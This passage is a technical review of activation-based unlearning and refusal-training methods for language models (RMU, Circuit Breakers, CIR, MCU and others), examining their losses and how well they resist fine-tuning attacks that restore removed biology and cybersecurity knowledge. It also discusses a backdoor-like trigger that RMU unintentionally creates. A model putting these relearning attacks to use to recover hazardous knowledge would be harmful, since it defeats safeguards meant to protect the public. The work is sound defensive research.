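Sondej and Yang do not explain how they arrived at 40%, but these numbers give a similar figure. Xiao and colleagues report 57.6% accuracy for the original model on a similarly filtered set of questions. From that baseline, the best Circuit Breakers run lowered accuracy by 13.9 points and the best MLP Breaking run lowered it by 20.2 points, a 45% larger drop. In the other four layer ranges, the drop with MLP Breaking was between 1.5 and 2.7 times as large as with Circuit Breakers.

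The table does not show that the location caused this gain because, going by Sondej and Yang's definitions, the two rows also differ in the loss. Their appendix suggests that switching to the dot product helps a lot, so some of the 40% probably comes from the loss. To separate the two effects, they would need to run the dot product on the residual stream and the cosine on MLP outputs.

The evidence for the combination is fairly good. MLP Breaking did better in all five layer ranges, by 3.6 to 10.4 points, although Sondej and Yang report only one number per range and no error bars.

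### MLP Breaking without filtering

Using Llama-3.1-8B, Xiao and colleagues tested MLP Breaking on its own and compared it with RMU. The three forget sets were the two WMDP topics and Years, a set of twentieth-century events with their dates. The table shows the rise in WikiText loss relative to the original model, whose MMLU accuracy was 65.1%. The last column gives accuracy on held-out facts after the relearning test.

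| Forget set | Method | MMLU | Rise in WikiText loss | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | RMU | 52.8% | 20.7% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| Cybersecurity | MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 13.2% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| Biology | RMU | 45.5% | 30.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| Biology | MLP Breaking | 58.7% | 36.4% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| Years | RMU | 56.8% | 20.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% |
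| Years | MLP Breaking | 60.8% | 23.9% | 27.0% | 51.5% |

MLP Breaking preserved 4 to 13 points more MMLU accuracy than RMU on every forget set. But it raised WikiText loss more in two of the three cases, and relearning brought back most of the knowledge. On cybersecurity, accuracy returned to within two points of the original model's. On biology, relearning recovered more after MLP Breaking than after RMU.

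A loss that does not reward long additions can still do a lot of damage. A 13% rise in WikiText loss is over a hundred times the 0.1% that Sondej and Yang allow for their own method. The damage probably comes partly from the shared weights.

The choice of loss mattered more once Xiao and colleagues added CIR to both methods. Accuracy after relearning was then 37.2% with MLP Breaking and 50.5% with RMU on cybersecurity, and 29.7% and 47.6% on biology. RMU did slightly better on Years, at 37.4% against 39.4% for MLP Breaking, but it raised WikiText loss by about 10%, compared with only 1% for MLP Breaking. Overall, these results favour MLP Breaking, but RMU acts on the residual stream, so the two methods differ in location as well as loss.

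### Squared dot products and toxic language

A dot product can also measure how much of a particular concept an activation contains. Atil and colleagues used this measure in an objective that lowered the toxicity of models' text by 6–24%. They had first tried their objective for unlearning dangerous knowledge, which lowered toxicity by only 2–3%.

They began by training a classifier at each of several layers of the unedited model to recognise toxic text from the activation of the last token. The classifier's weight vector at layer i, wᵢ, serves as that layer's toxicity direction. They then fine-tuned the model on toxic text with the forget loss

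L_forget = sum over chosen layers of (hᵢ · wᵢ)²,

where hᵢ is the last token's activation at layer i. They chose nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the model. Separate directions were necessary because in Llama-3.1-8B the directions from different layers mostly had a cosine below 0.5 with each other.

Squaring the dot product replaces the clip, since a negative dot product now also raises the loss. It also makes the gradient grow with the size of the dot product. For a direction w of length 1, the gradient has length 20 when the dot product is 10, and length 2 when the dot product is 1. In MLP Breaking, the gradient has the same length in both cases.

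Zero is not always the right target for h · w, however. This kind of classifier normally predicts toxicity from h · w + b, where b is a constant, so when h · w is zero, the prediction depends only on b and could still be "toxic". The loss also pulls h · w back toward zero when the activation already lies far on the non-toxic side.

Atil and colleagues tested the models on difficult prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. They don't specify whether 6–24% means percentage points or a relative reduction, but their combined scores suggest percentage points. The combined score for toxicity is the share of non-toxic outputs times MMLU accuracy corrected for guessing. Llama's score rose from 0.34 to 0.43. If its MMLU accuracy started at 65.1% and did not improve, the share of toxic outputs fell from about 36% to 20% or less. A relative reduction of 24% would have left it at about 28%.

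The other models' scores rose much less, from 0.32 to 0.34 for Mistral-7B, from 0.43 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.32 to 0.35 for Olmo3-7B. Still, RMU and Adaptive RMU did not improve on the unedited model in any of the four cases. Atil and colleagues report the largest improvements in toxicity for Mistral and Llama, so Mistral's small rise suggests it lost some general knowledge.

The jump from 2–3% to 6–24% is weak evidence for the squared dot product itself, because the new objective also uses learned directions instead of a random one and acts on many layers. The layers clearly matter, since toxicity stayed close to its original level when Atil and colleagues edited only one or two layers of Llama, and fell further on average when they edited three or more. Which layers they edited mattered nearly as much as how many, and groups that included middle and late layers tended to do best.

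The training curves also differ a lot between models. In Mistral the loss fell fairly consistently across layers, while in Llama it fell in the middle and late layers but rose in earlier ones. In Olmo it rose sharply in the late layers, and in Qwen it exceeded 80 in some late layers. Atil and colleagues take this as a sign that Qwen's activations are hard to make perpendicular to the toxicity direction.

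A simpler explanation is that the loss depends on the length of the activations because, unlike MLP Breaking, it does not divide by the norm. Suppose two activations with norms 10 and 50 both have a cosine of 0.1 with a direction of length 1. Their dot products are 1 and 5, so their losses, which are the squared dot products, are 1 and 25. Late layers could start with the highest losses just because the residual stream is longer there, and the loss could rise during training because activations grew longer without turning toward w. A loss of 80 at one layer corresponds to a dot product of about 9, under 5% of the length of an activation with norm 200. Dividing each term by the layer's average squared norm would make the curves easier to interpret.

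### Losses that mix distance and cosine

Some methods for making models refuse harmful requests combine several measures in one loss. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) rewards a large Euclidean distance |h − h0| on unsafe text and penalises it on safe text. Another term keeps the model's predictions on safe text close to the original ones. The loss also includes the average cosine similarity between pairs of activations, a term that *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) describes as clustering the harmful activations.

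Distance and cosine terms can share a weakness here. For example, two unsafe activations might each have length 10 and be perpendicular to each other. Adding the same vector of length 100, perpendicular to both, moves each activation a distance of 100 and raises the cosine between them from 0 to 0.99. Both terms improve a great deal, although each sum still contains its original activation in full. Lengthening the added vector would keep improving the distance term, and only the terms on safe text would limit its length, to the extent that the vector also affects that text.

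*Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* proposes a more general loss, of which it considers Circuit Breakers and Representation Bending simplified special cases. On harmful text, the new activation should be far from the original one and close to some chosen target p. This is a triplet loss, which typically has the form

ReLU(d(h, p) − d(h, h0) + m),

where d is a distance and m is a margin. Training stops once h is closer to p than to h0 by at least m.

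With Euclidean distances, long additions still lower such a loss, but they can't bring it to zero. Suppose h0 and p are perpendicular and both have length 10, with m = 10. The unedited activation has a loss of 24.1. Adding a vector of length 100 at a right angle to both makes the two distances almost equal and lowers the loss to 11.0. The loss stays above 10 however long this vector becomes, while moving h to p brings it to zero.

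The general loss does not specify its distance functions, and it allows separate ones for the target and the original activation and for harmful and harmless text. A researcher could therefore replace one Euclidean distance with a cosine and keep everything else the same. This would isolate the effect of the measure better than comparing Representation Bending with Circuit Breakers, which differ in several terms.

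## The loss that protects other behaviour

The retain loss limits damage to the model's behaviour on other text by comparing each activation h on the retain set with h0, the original model's activation for the same token.

RMU uses the squared distance between the edited model's activation h and the original model's activation h0, |h − h0|². Circuit Breakers uses the unsquared distance, |h − h0|. Sondej and Yang adopt this loss for CIR and apply it to the residual stream, although their forget loss acts on MLP outputs. Atil and colleagues use 1 − cos(h, h0).

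### How strongly each loss resists drift

Let d = h − h0 be the drift of a retained activation, and θ the angle between h and h0. The gradients with respect to h are:

- 2d for the squared distance, with length 2|d|.
- d/|d| for the plain distance, with length 1 for any drift other than zero.
- A vector at a right angle to h for the cosine loss, with length sin θ / |h|.

The table gives the loss and then the length of its gradient for an original activation of length 10.

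| Drift | Squared distance | Distance | Cosine loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 at a right angle to h0 | 0.01 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 1 | 0.00005 / 0.001 |
| 10 at a right angle to h0 | 100 / 20 | 10 / 1 | 0.29 / 0.05 |
| 100 at a right angle to h0 | 10,000 / 200 | 100 / 1 | 0.90 / 0.01 |
| 10 along h0, doubling it | 100 / 20 | 10 / 1 | 0 / 0 |

Squared distance hardly resists a small drift but strongly resists a large one. It also gives outliers more weight than plain distance does. A token with a drift of 10 adds as much to the squared loss as 100 tokens with a drift of 1. With plain distance, it adds only as much as 10 of those tokens.

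Suppose the forget loss pushes a retained activation away from h0 with a constant gradient of length 0.5, and the retain weight is 1. With squared distance, the activation stops drifting 0.25 from h0, where the two gradients cancel. With plain distance, the retain gradient is stronger than the forget gradient, so the activation stays close to h0. If the forget gradient has length 2 instead, squared distance stops the drift 1 from h0, but plain distance never stops it.

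The cosine gradient is weak for small drifts, strongest when a perpendicular drift is as long as h0, and weak again for very large drifts. It also turns the activation h without shortening it, so after a perpendicular drift about ten times as long as h0, it would return h to its original direction but leave it about ten times its original length.

### Doubling every retained activation

If training doubled every retained activation, so that h = 2h0, the squared distance would be |h0|², the plain distance |h0| and the cosine loss zero. Atil and colleagues see the zero cosine loss as an advantage, because they regard the changes in length that fine-tuning causes as harmless.

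That is reasonable for small changes. In the earlier example, a layer's addition turned a stream of length 10 by 11.3°. With a stream 1% longer, the turn would be 11.2°, but with one twice as long it would be only 5.7°. RMU trains only three layers, so the layers after them would keep adding vectors of the same length. The cosine loss could then be zero at the trained layer while activations in later layers pointed in the wrong directions.

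Atil and colleagues report that their method preserved general ability well except in Llama-3.1-8B. This shows that a cosine retain loss can work, but it doesn't test their claim about length, since activations may have kept roughly their original lengths in the successful runs. They measured general ability with MMLU, which can miss a loss of confidence. The evidence that length affects later layers is stronger, so their claim probably holds for length changes of a few percent but not for a doubling, and a cosine loss treats both the same.

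Like RMU's forget loss, the squared distance contains a separate length term, here (|h| − |h0|)². A researcher who wants to allow small changes in length could give that term a smaller weight in the retain loss instead of dropping it.

### What the retain weight balances

RMU's retain loss starts at zero because the edited model is still identical to the original, while the forget loss starts high. This leaves room for forgetting even though the retain weight on Zephyr-7B is 1200.

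Suppose a forget-set activation has length 5 and is at a right angle to a target of length 6.5. It is 8.2 from the target, so its forget loss is 67 and its gradient has length 16.4. For a retained activation with drift d, the weighted retain gradient has length 2 · 1200 · |d|, which reaches 16.4 at a drift of about 0.007. At that drift, the weighted retain loss is only 0.06, far smaller than the forget loss despite the weight of 1200. The weight therefore sets how far retained activations can drift before the retain gradient is as large as the forget gradient.

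The same weight allows more drift if the target is longer. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) kept the weight at 1200 for Llama-3-8B but raised the target length to 20, which increases the balancing drift in the example from 0.007 to 0.017. They chose weights between 5 and 50 for several methods that compare output probabilities instead of activations.

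Replacing squared distances with cosines changes the scale of both terms. For a small drift at a right angle to h0,

1 − cos(h, h0) ≈ |d|² / (2|h0|²),

so the retain gradient shrinks by a factor of 2|h0|². The part of the forget gradient that turns the activation shrinks by 2c|h|, where c is the target length. If forget and retain activations have the same length, keeping the old balance requires multiplying the weight by |h0|/c. With c = 6.5, a weight of 1200 becomes about 920 for activations of length 5, and about 9,200 for activations of length 50. A fixed weight is therefore unlikely to suit every model, which supports Atil and colleagues' decision to learn it during training.

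Circuit Breakers combines a cosine forget loss, which has no units, with a retain loss measured in units of activation length. Zou and colleagues weight the two terms equally by the end of training, but the forget gradient is at most a tenth as long as the retain gradient for activations of length 10, and at most a fiftieth as long for activations of length 50. The overall scale α doesn't correct this imbalance because it multiplies both terms.

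### When the retain term undoes the forgetting

Even when the two loss terms are weighted sensibly, they can conflict because they change the same parameters. Suppose the last matrix of an MLP receives the input k for a forget-set token and k′ for a retain-set token. Both inputs have length 1, and their dot product is 0.8. A forget step that changes the output for k by −1 along some direction also changes the output for k′ by −0.8. If a retain step then fully repairs the output for k′, it changes the output for k by 0.8 · 0.8 = 0.64, which undoes nearly two thirds of the forgetting. With a dot product of 0.1, the repair would undo only 1% of it.

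Such an overlap would explain the abrupt reversal that Sondej and Yang saw when they used Circuit Breakers on cybersecurity knowledge. Their retain set was web pages on computer science and technology, which probably have much in common with cybersecurity text. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because they did not measure the overlap in this run.

Stopping earlier would not have helped, because the forgetting was even less robust when Sondej and Yang began the fine-tuning attack from the point of lowest accuracy. They also found that small changes in the settings could shift the balance between the two terms.

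Leaving out the retain term doesn't solve the problem either. Sondej and Yang used no retain training in their search over layers. When they ran Circuit Breakers without CIR in that search, accuracy after the fine-tuning attack was between 55.2% and 57.3% in all five layer ranges, close to the original model's. The forget updates themselves were therefore easy to reverse. Sondej and Yang link this weakness to disruption, even when it is as small as 0.1%.

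Retain training may also fail to protect text outside the retain set. Sondej and Yang tested Gradient Difference, a method that raises the prediction error on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. The retain training protected WikiText poorly, and often failed to protect even held-out text from the same source as the retain set. They argue that repairing a damaged model is slow and takes a lot of compute because pretraining has tuned the weights so finely.

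### Harmless questions that contain forget-set words

Dang and colleagues, three of whom also worked on Adaptive RMU, tested for damage that a standard MMLU score can miss. They took ordinary MMLU questions and replaced one wrong answer with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in the WMDP forget set. (Their sample prompt has "SARS-CoV-19".) In one question, the virus is listed among the possible effects of a facial nerve injury. The question should be no harder than before, because the right answer is still there and the new option is obviously wrong.

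Accuracy rose slightly for the original Zephyr-7B, from 58.4% to 59.8%, but fell from 56.8% to 47.3% for the version unlearned with RMU. The drop was larger in two other models unlearned with RMU. Accuracy fell from 60.3% to 34.4% in Llama-3-8B, and from 58.2% to 27.2% in Mistral-7B, which is close to guessing.

The problem also occurs with methods that train on output probabilities instead of RMU's squared distances. After each of six such methods, Zephyr's accuracy was between 24.9% and 43.2% on the altered questions, but still between 53.5% and 56.2% on ordinary MMLU.

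Dang and colleagues compare this to a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave whenever it appears in the input. If RMU trains the model to move activations to the fixed target whenever certain words appear, those words will also disrupt its answers to harmless questions. The trigger is an unintended side effect of the forget loss.

Two other experiments fit this explanation. Accuracy on the altered questions tended to fall as the target became longer, as we would expect if the trigger adds a larger disturbance. Phrases also did more damage when they were closer in meaning to the forget-set documents they came from.

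Their mathematical model is less convincing. It treats the disturbance from a forget-set word as small, zero-mean Gaussian noise, whereas the backdoor explanation implies a consistent shift toward one target. To check the assumption, they plot the changes in activations along the two main directions of change and find them centred near zero. But the standard method for finding these directions subtracts the mean first, which would centre the plot even if there were a consistent shift.

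### Adding noise to retained activations

Their remedy, Random Noise Augmentation, changes only the retain term. At each training step:

1. Run retain text through the frozen original model and record h0 at layer 7.
2. Draw a new vector δ of random Gaussian noise, with mean zero and variance ν in each entry.
3. Use h0 + δ in place of h0, so that RMU's retain loss becomes |h − h0 − δ|².

The aim is to make the model less sensitive to disturbances from forget-set words. Dang and colleagues tried ten values of ν between 0.01 and 0.1 for each activation-based method on Zephyr and reported the best, which was 0.03 for RMU.

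The table shows accuracy without and with the noise. RSV, a variant they also tested, sets the target to h0 plus a random vector of length 10.

| Model and method | WMDP | MMLU | MMLU with inserted name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 28.2% → 29.8% | 56.8% → 56.9% | 47.3% → 52.3% |
| Zephyr-7B, Adaptive RMU | 28.6% → 30.0% | 56.7% → 56.4% | 43.3% → 56.6% |
| Zephyr-7B, RSV | 28.4% → 29.6% | 56.6% → 57.1% | 48.8% → 56.4% |
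| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 31.4% → 34.6% | 60.3% → 60.2% | 34.4% → 47.3% |
| Mistral-7B, RMU | 31.7% → 31.7% | 58.2% → 58.6% | 27.2% → 42.2% |

The noise helped in every case, and ordinary MMLU accuracy barely changed. But Llama and Mistral still did much worse on the altered questions than on ordinary ones. For RMU on Zephyr, weight decay and dropout, two standard ways of reducing overfitting, each gave nearly half the gain from noise, but they made Adaptive RMU worse.

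It is not obvious why the noise works, because it doesn't change what RMU's retain loss rewards on average. The noise has mean zero and Zephyr's activations have 4,096 entries, so the average loss is

average of |d − δ|² = |d|² + 4096ν.

The second part is constant, so the noise makes individual steps more random but leaves the average gradient at 2d. If ν = 0.03 is a variance, δ has a length of about 11, which is longer than RMU's target of 6.5. If the code treats ν as a standard deviation, the length is about 1.9.

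Noise may help partly by weakening the forgetting. Dang and colleagues train with Adam, an optimiser that takes smaller steps when gradients are noisy, and the retain weight of 1200 magnifies the noise in the gradient. This fits the slight rise in WMDP accuracy in four of the five rows, and a test on BBC news articles supports it more strongly. RMU with a target length of 150 had lowered a Llama-2-7B model's score on questions about the forget set from 64.2 to 13.7. With noise, that score was between 48.6 and 53.9, and the score on retained questions rose from 18.0 to between 43.5 and 51.0, so the noise brought back unwanted knowledge along with the rest.

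This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Adaptive RMU on Zephyr gained 13.3 points on the altered questions while its WMDP accuracy rose by only 1.4. A comparison with a weaker, noise-free run at the same WMDP accuracy would show how much the noise contributes.

The paper also offers a theoretical guarantee, but it is a weak one. It gives the probability that noise cancels the effect of a forget-set word as

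1/2 − (1/π) arctan[√(η/ν) / (1 + r)],

where η is the variance of the disturbance from the word, and r is the ratio of the loss gradients with and without the word. This probability never exceeds one half. If η = ν and r = 1, it is 35%. The derivation also appears to contain a mistake, because combining the two noise terms should give √(1 + r²) instead of 1 + r. The corrected probability is 30%. The calculation also assumes that the finished model has random noise in its activations, although training adds noise only to the retain targets.

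Noise did not help RMU when Dang and colleagues inserted longer phrases from the forget set. On Zephyr, accuracy without noise fell from 52.7% with two-word phrases to 41.8% with sixteen-word phrases, and adding noise lowered it by a further 0.4 to 1.8 points. Although noise helps the model answer some harmless questions, models trained with it also relearned the removed knowledge faster.

### Why ordinary retain scores miss this damage

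A retain loss constrains activations only on the text in the retain set. Dang and colleagues used WikiText, which dates from 2016, four years before SARS-CoV-2 was named, so their retain set contained no harmless uses of the name. Measuring loss on WikiText afterwards would not reveal any damage to those uses, because that text also lacks the name.

MMLU covers a wider range of topics, but most of its questions don't contain words from the forget set. It has 57 subjects, so if they all counted equally, a drop of 40 points in one would lower the average by only 0.7 points. In the Llama-3-8B model unlearned with RMU, accuracy was 60.3% on MMLU as a whole but only 34.7% on college biology and 29.0% on computer security. These questions were unaltered, so the damage also affects people who ask ordinary questions about nearby subjects.

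Inserting forget-set words into ordinary questions is an easy way to detect some of this damage. Training on harmless text that contains those words might reduce the damage, but it could also worsen the conflict between the two terms, because such text probably activates many of the same neurons as the forget set. If the dot product between their inputs were 0.9, fully repairing the harmless output would undo 81% of the forgetting.

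## Removing shared directions before unlearning

Forget and retain steps conflict when their tokens have similar inputs. This happens often because even very different texts produce activations that share directions. Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), the filter that Sondej and Yang combine with MLP Breaking, removes these shared directions before each update.

### Why changing the measure does not solve this

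Suppose an activation is h0 = (8, 6), where the 8 lies along a direction that nearly all text shares and the 6 lies along a direction specific to the fact. The table shows the effect of erasing either part. The last column uses a target of length 20 at a right angle to h0, as RMU might.

| Change | h | Dot product with h0 | Cosine with h0 | Squared distance to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (8, 6) | 100 | 1.00 | 500 |
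| Erase the shared part | (0, 6) | 36 | 0.60 | 436 |
| Erase the specific part | (8, 0) | 64 | 0.80 | 464 |

All three values fall further when training erases the shared part, which is the part that unrelated text also needs.

The inputs cause a second problem, because a step on one token also moves the outputs for tokens with similar inputs. Suppose a forget-set input and an unrelated input each have length 1 and share a component of length 0.8, with their remaining parts at right angles to each other. Their dot product is 0.64, so the unrelated output moves 64% as far as the intended one. If the step uses only the unshared part of the forget-set input, the unrelated output does not move. The intended output moves 36% as far as before, which a larger step can make up for.

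### The France and Spain example

As an example of the overlap, the weight gradient in Llama-3.2-1B for making "Paris" less likely in "The capital of France is Paris" has a cosine of 0.84 with the gradient for making "Madrid" less likely in "The capital of Spain is Madrid". Sondej and Yang report that unlearning the first fact weakens the second 84% as strongly. Sondej and colleagues later clarified that this number comes from the gradient comparison, not from an unlearning run.

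A small step along the first gradient weakens the Spanish fact 84% as much only if both gradients have the same length. If the Spanish gradient were half as long, the figure would be 42%.

For a single token, the weight gradient is the product of the activation a that enters a module and the gradient g at the module's output. The cosine between two such products is

cos(a, a′) · cos(g, g′).

With one token per fact, an overlap of 0.84 would require both cosines to be at least 0.84 in absolute value, and reducing either to zero would remove the overlap. Real sentences have several tokens, so this holds only roughly. The loss in this example acts on the model's predictions, but a is the same whichever loss produces g, so the activation part of the overlap affects similarity objectives too.

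The overlap depends heavily on wording. It was 54% for the German version of the French fact and 48% for the Spanish version, but only 16% for the Russian one. Facts such as "Salt contains sodium" overlapped by about 10%. Sondej and Yang attribute the differences between languages to how similar their words are, but the Portuguese version overlapped by only 4% even though it closely resembles the Spanish one.

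Overlapping gradients make collateral damage likely but don't prove that it happens. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested the link more directly in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and varied how much the models' representations of biology overlapped with those of other topics. To reduce the overlap, they let biology articles update only a small group of parameters and made the model process a tenth of the other articles without that group. They applied these restrictions for different shares of training, from none to all of it. They then used the same data and methods to unlearn biology from every model.

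For the same increase in biology loss, RMU and a form of gradient ascent each did about a quarter as much damage to performance on other text in the most separated models as in the ordinary one. A third method, which pushes the weights away from their original values, did about three quarters as much, with overlapping error bars. RMU did little damage to any of the models, so its absolute improvement was small. One model with little separation did about as well as the most separated ones.

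This is good evidence that shared structure contributes to the damage, but Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure may change other properties too. For example, the procedure concentrates biology knowledge in a few parameters, which might make it easier to remove even if the overlap stayed the same.

### How CIR builds an update

Sondej and Yang first filtered individual weights, using the fact about Italy's capital to predict which changes would harm the fact about Spain's capital. The remaining harm was 33% as large as the desired effect on a paraphrase of the French fact. Removing whole rows and columns of the update lowered this to 5%. Each row corresponds to one entry of g and each column to one entry of a, so the harm is tied more closely to the entries of these two vectors than to individual weights.

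A single entry can help encode several concepts, however, so CIR removes directions instead. It works as follows:

1. Run the forget text through the model and backpropagate the forget loss. For each trained MLP module, record a and g at every token.
2. After a full pass, compute the average activation and the leading *principal components*, the directions along which activations vary most around that average. Do the same for the gradients.
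3. On the next pass, subtract from each new activation its component along the average and then its components along the first 24 principal components. For gradients, use the first 36.
4. Multiply the filtered activations and gradients to get the weight update, rescale it to a fixed size and apply it. A retain step can follow.
5. Recompute the averages and principal components after every pass.

With m as the average activation scaled to length 1 and pᵢ as the principal components, the filter for activations is

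a′ = a − (a · m)m,
a_filtered = a′ − (a′ · p₁)p₁ − … − (a′ · p₂₄)p₂₄.

The first pass collects vectors without changing any weights. If a principal component is not orthogonal to m, the second line, as written, puts back a little of what the first line removed.

Removing any number of components from 12 to 48 gave about the same performance, but removing only the average worked poorly. An MLP's input in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the filter discards under 1% of the directions.

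CIR removes common directions before unlearning, on the assumption that they are irrelevant to the facts being unlearned. Sondej and Yang got the best results by computing these directions on the forget set itself, where they include the topic as well as ordinary grammar. When Sondej and colleagues translated the leading directions for biology into words, they found terms such as "virus" and "outbreaks" alongside "the" and "in". CIR therefore leaves alone most of the model's general knowledge of viruses and targets details that distinguish one fact from another.

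### Are the leading directions really shared?

Sondej and colleagues found that, at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the first 50 principal components of the biology forget set accounted for 36.4% of the variance of activations on the retain set. They conclude that these directions are not specific to the forget set.

That conclusion is too strong, because the leading directions are, in relative terms, more typical of the forget set than the later ones. The first ten components held 19.3% of the variance on forget text and 4.5% on retain text, a ratio of 4.3, while the ratio for components 300 to 400 was 1.4. The leading directions still make poor targets, because the damage depends on the absolute share of retain variance a direction holds. Each of the first ten components held about 0.45% of the retain variance, compared with about 0.04% for each of the later ones.

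This suggests weakening the leading directions instead of deleting them. Suppose a change xᵢ along direction i contributes fᵢxᵢ to forgetting and rᵢxᵢ² to damage, where rᵢ is the retain variance. The best update for a given amount of damage has

xᵢ proportional to fᵢ / rᵢ.

With f = (2, 1) and r = (16, 1), an unfiltered update achieves 0.62 units of forgetting per unit of damage budget. Deleting the first direction raises this to 1.00, while dividing each component by rᵢ instead raises it to 1.12. Deletion achieves most of the improvement in this example, but it would do badly if a leading direction carried most of the forgetting signal.

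RepSelect, the successor to CIR, divides each of the leading 512 components by a factor that grows with its singular value, a measure of its strength in the weight gradient. In the main experiments, these components come from the forget set. Taking them from the retain set and dividing by squared singular values, which is closer to the formula above, worked better in later tests.

### Disruption and relearning in 50 runs

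Sondej and Yang support this strict filtering with a study of 50 unlearning runs on WMDP cybersecurity questions, using Llama-3.1-8B. They split each run into two phases at the point where the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. They recorded the accuracy reached in the first phase, continued unlearning, and then applied the same fine-tuning attack to every model until it converged.

The attack restored accuracy at most to its level at the end of the first phase. For example, if accuracy fell from 58% to 45% in the first phase and to 30% in the second, the attack could raise it back only to 45%.

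Sondej and Yang explain this in a similar way to the reversal they saw with Circuit Breakers, except that here the attacker's text repairs the damaged general representations. The text is much less useful for restoring a representation specific to some other fact.

The pattern fits this explanation, but the study has several weaknesses. Sondej and Yang found by trial and error that 0.1% was the highest threshold at which the pattern held, so the threshold needs testing on new runs. All 50 runs used variants of CIR, with different losses, learning rates and numbers of components, so they provide little evidence about unfiltered methods. Longer runs also cause more disruption. Sondej and colleagues found that longer runs produced more forgetting before an attack but less robustness afterwards, so the number of updates could explain part of the result.

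Their later experiments also contradict a strict reading of the rule, because some of the forgetting that came with more disruption survived relearning. They set different limits on how much RepSelect could disrupt the model, measured by the KL divergence between the original and edited models' predictions on WikiText. After relearning, the probability of the correct answer was 7.7% with a limit of 0.003 and 0.5% with a limit of 0.3, compared with 16.8% for the original model.

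The loosest budgets reduced MMLU accuracy too much to be useful, from 71.3% to 61.4% at 0.1 and 49.4% at 0.3. At budgets up to 0.03, accuracy stayed at 68.7% or higher. The unfiltered methods did not get below 11.0% at any budget. The directions an update changes therefore seem to matter more than whether it crosses a particular disruption threshold.

### The WMDP results and their unequal budgets

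In their main comparison, Sondej and Yang tested CIR with MLP Breaking against Circuit Breakers and Gradient Difference. They allowed at most 0.1% disruption for CIR and 3% for the other two. After relearning, CIR still reduced accuracy 80 times as much as the best baseline on biology and 30 times as much on cybersecurity.

Such large ratios mostly reflect how little the baselines achieved. Llama's accuracy started roughly 39 points above guessing on biology and 33 on cybersecurity. Unless CIR pushed accuracy below guessing, the best baseline's lasting reduction was therefore about half a point on biology and one point on cybersecurity. If the baseline had lowered biology accuracy by another half point, the biology ratio would have halved. The test sets were also small, with about 22 biology and 33 cybersecurity questions, a fifth of the 112 and 165 that Sondej and Yang held out.

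The larger disruption budget may not have helped the baselines much. If relearning easily reverses disruptive unlearning, it would erase most of what they gained between 0.1% and 3%. CIR gained little when Sondej and Yang raised its budget to 1%. The evidence that CIR outperforms the baselines is convincing, since they achieved almost nothing at 0.1%, but the ratios don't measure how much better CIR is at equal disruption.

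CIR was also fast, taking about 2.2 seconds of GPU time per biology fact and 1.2 per cybersecurity fact. It still worked without any retain training, but less well, with accuracy after relearning at 51% on biology and 41% on cybersecurity.

The RepSelect experiments give a fairer comparison, because Sondej and colleagues held every method to the same KL budget of 0.01 and gave each 30 tuning trials. Across three models and five datasets, RepSelect lowered the answer probability after relearning 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five baselines, with a median of 10. On biology in Llama-3.1-8B, the probability was originally 16.8%, and after relearning it was 3.8% with RepSelect and 14.8% with NPO. Without its filter, RepSelect failed to unlearn within the KL budget. Because RepSelect uses a loss on the model's predictions, these results support filtering in general but don't favour any similarity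 measure.

### Filtering inside the loss

CIR filters the update and leaves the forget loss unchanged. Xiao and colleagues propose *Minor Component Unlearning* (MCU), which instead filters the activations inside the loss. Before training, they collect the original model's activations on the forget set and compute the average direction and the first K − 1 principal components. Let P(h) be what remains of h after subtracting its components along these K directions. MLP Breaking then uses the dot product of P(h) and P(h0), divided by |P(h0)|², and RMU uses the squared distance from P(h) to its random target.

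If P removes the first direction, h0 = (8, 6) becomes P(h0) = (0, 6). Erasing the shared component, 8, no longer changes the loss, while erasing the other component, 6, reduces it to zero.

This may fix a problem that arises when CIR filters an ordinary MLP Breaking loss. If the filtered updates can change only the second coordinate, the dot product is 64 + 6h₂. It is still 64 when the specific part is gone (h₂ = 0) and reaches zero only at h₂ = −10.7, where the specific part has reversed and grown. A reversed component still carries the original information, so an attacker might restore it easily. With MCU, training stops at h₂ = 0. In practice, the two filters use different components and earlier layers also change, so this is only a possible explanation for the gain from combining them.

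Xiao and colleagues motivate MCU with two theorems. The first says that ordinary unlearning changes activations most along the directions in which they already vary most. If σₖ² is the variance along component k, the average squared change along it is proportional to σₖ², plus a small noise term. The second describes how much of that change an attacker reverses after T fine-tuning steps:

recovery along component k ≈ 1 − exp(−bσₖ²T),

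where b is a positive constant. If bT = 0.03, the attacker recovers 95% of the change along a component with variance 100, but only 3% along one with variance 1. Together, the theorems imply that ordinary unlearning puts most of its changes where an attacker can undo them fastest.

The proofs linearise the model, treating each activation as its original value plus a term proportional to the weight change. They also assume that a gradient at one token moves the activation at every other token by the same amount and in the same direction. The second assumption is a drastic simplification. If it were literally true, a forget step would move activations on harmless text exactly as much as on dangerous text, and selective unlearning would be impossible.

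The analysis also assumes that the attacker's text has roughly the same leading directions as the forget set, which is plausible for facts from the same field. In addition, it assumes that the target in the loss is small compared with the leading variation in activations. RMU normally uses a target longer than the original activations, so the first theorem does not usually cover it.

Xiao and colleagues argue that the conclusions still hold under moderate departures from these assumptions, and their measurements fit the general pattern. Relearning often reversed over 90% of the change along the leading components and much less of the change along the minor ones. This held for several forget losses, with and without CIR, and when they trained small adapters instead of all the weights.

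A more direct test varied which K directions MCU removes. It used MLP Breaking with CIR and compared removing the K leading directions, K middle-ranked ones and K random ones. Accuracy on cybersecurity after relearning was 31.6% for the leading directions, 36.9% for the middle-ranked ones and 37.6% for the random ones. It was 37.2% without MCU, so only removing the leading directions made much difference. On biology, the figures were 26.4%, 29.3% and 29.7%, compared with 29.7% for CIR alone.

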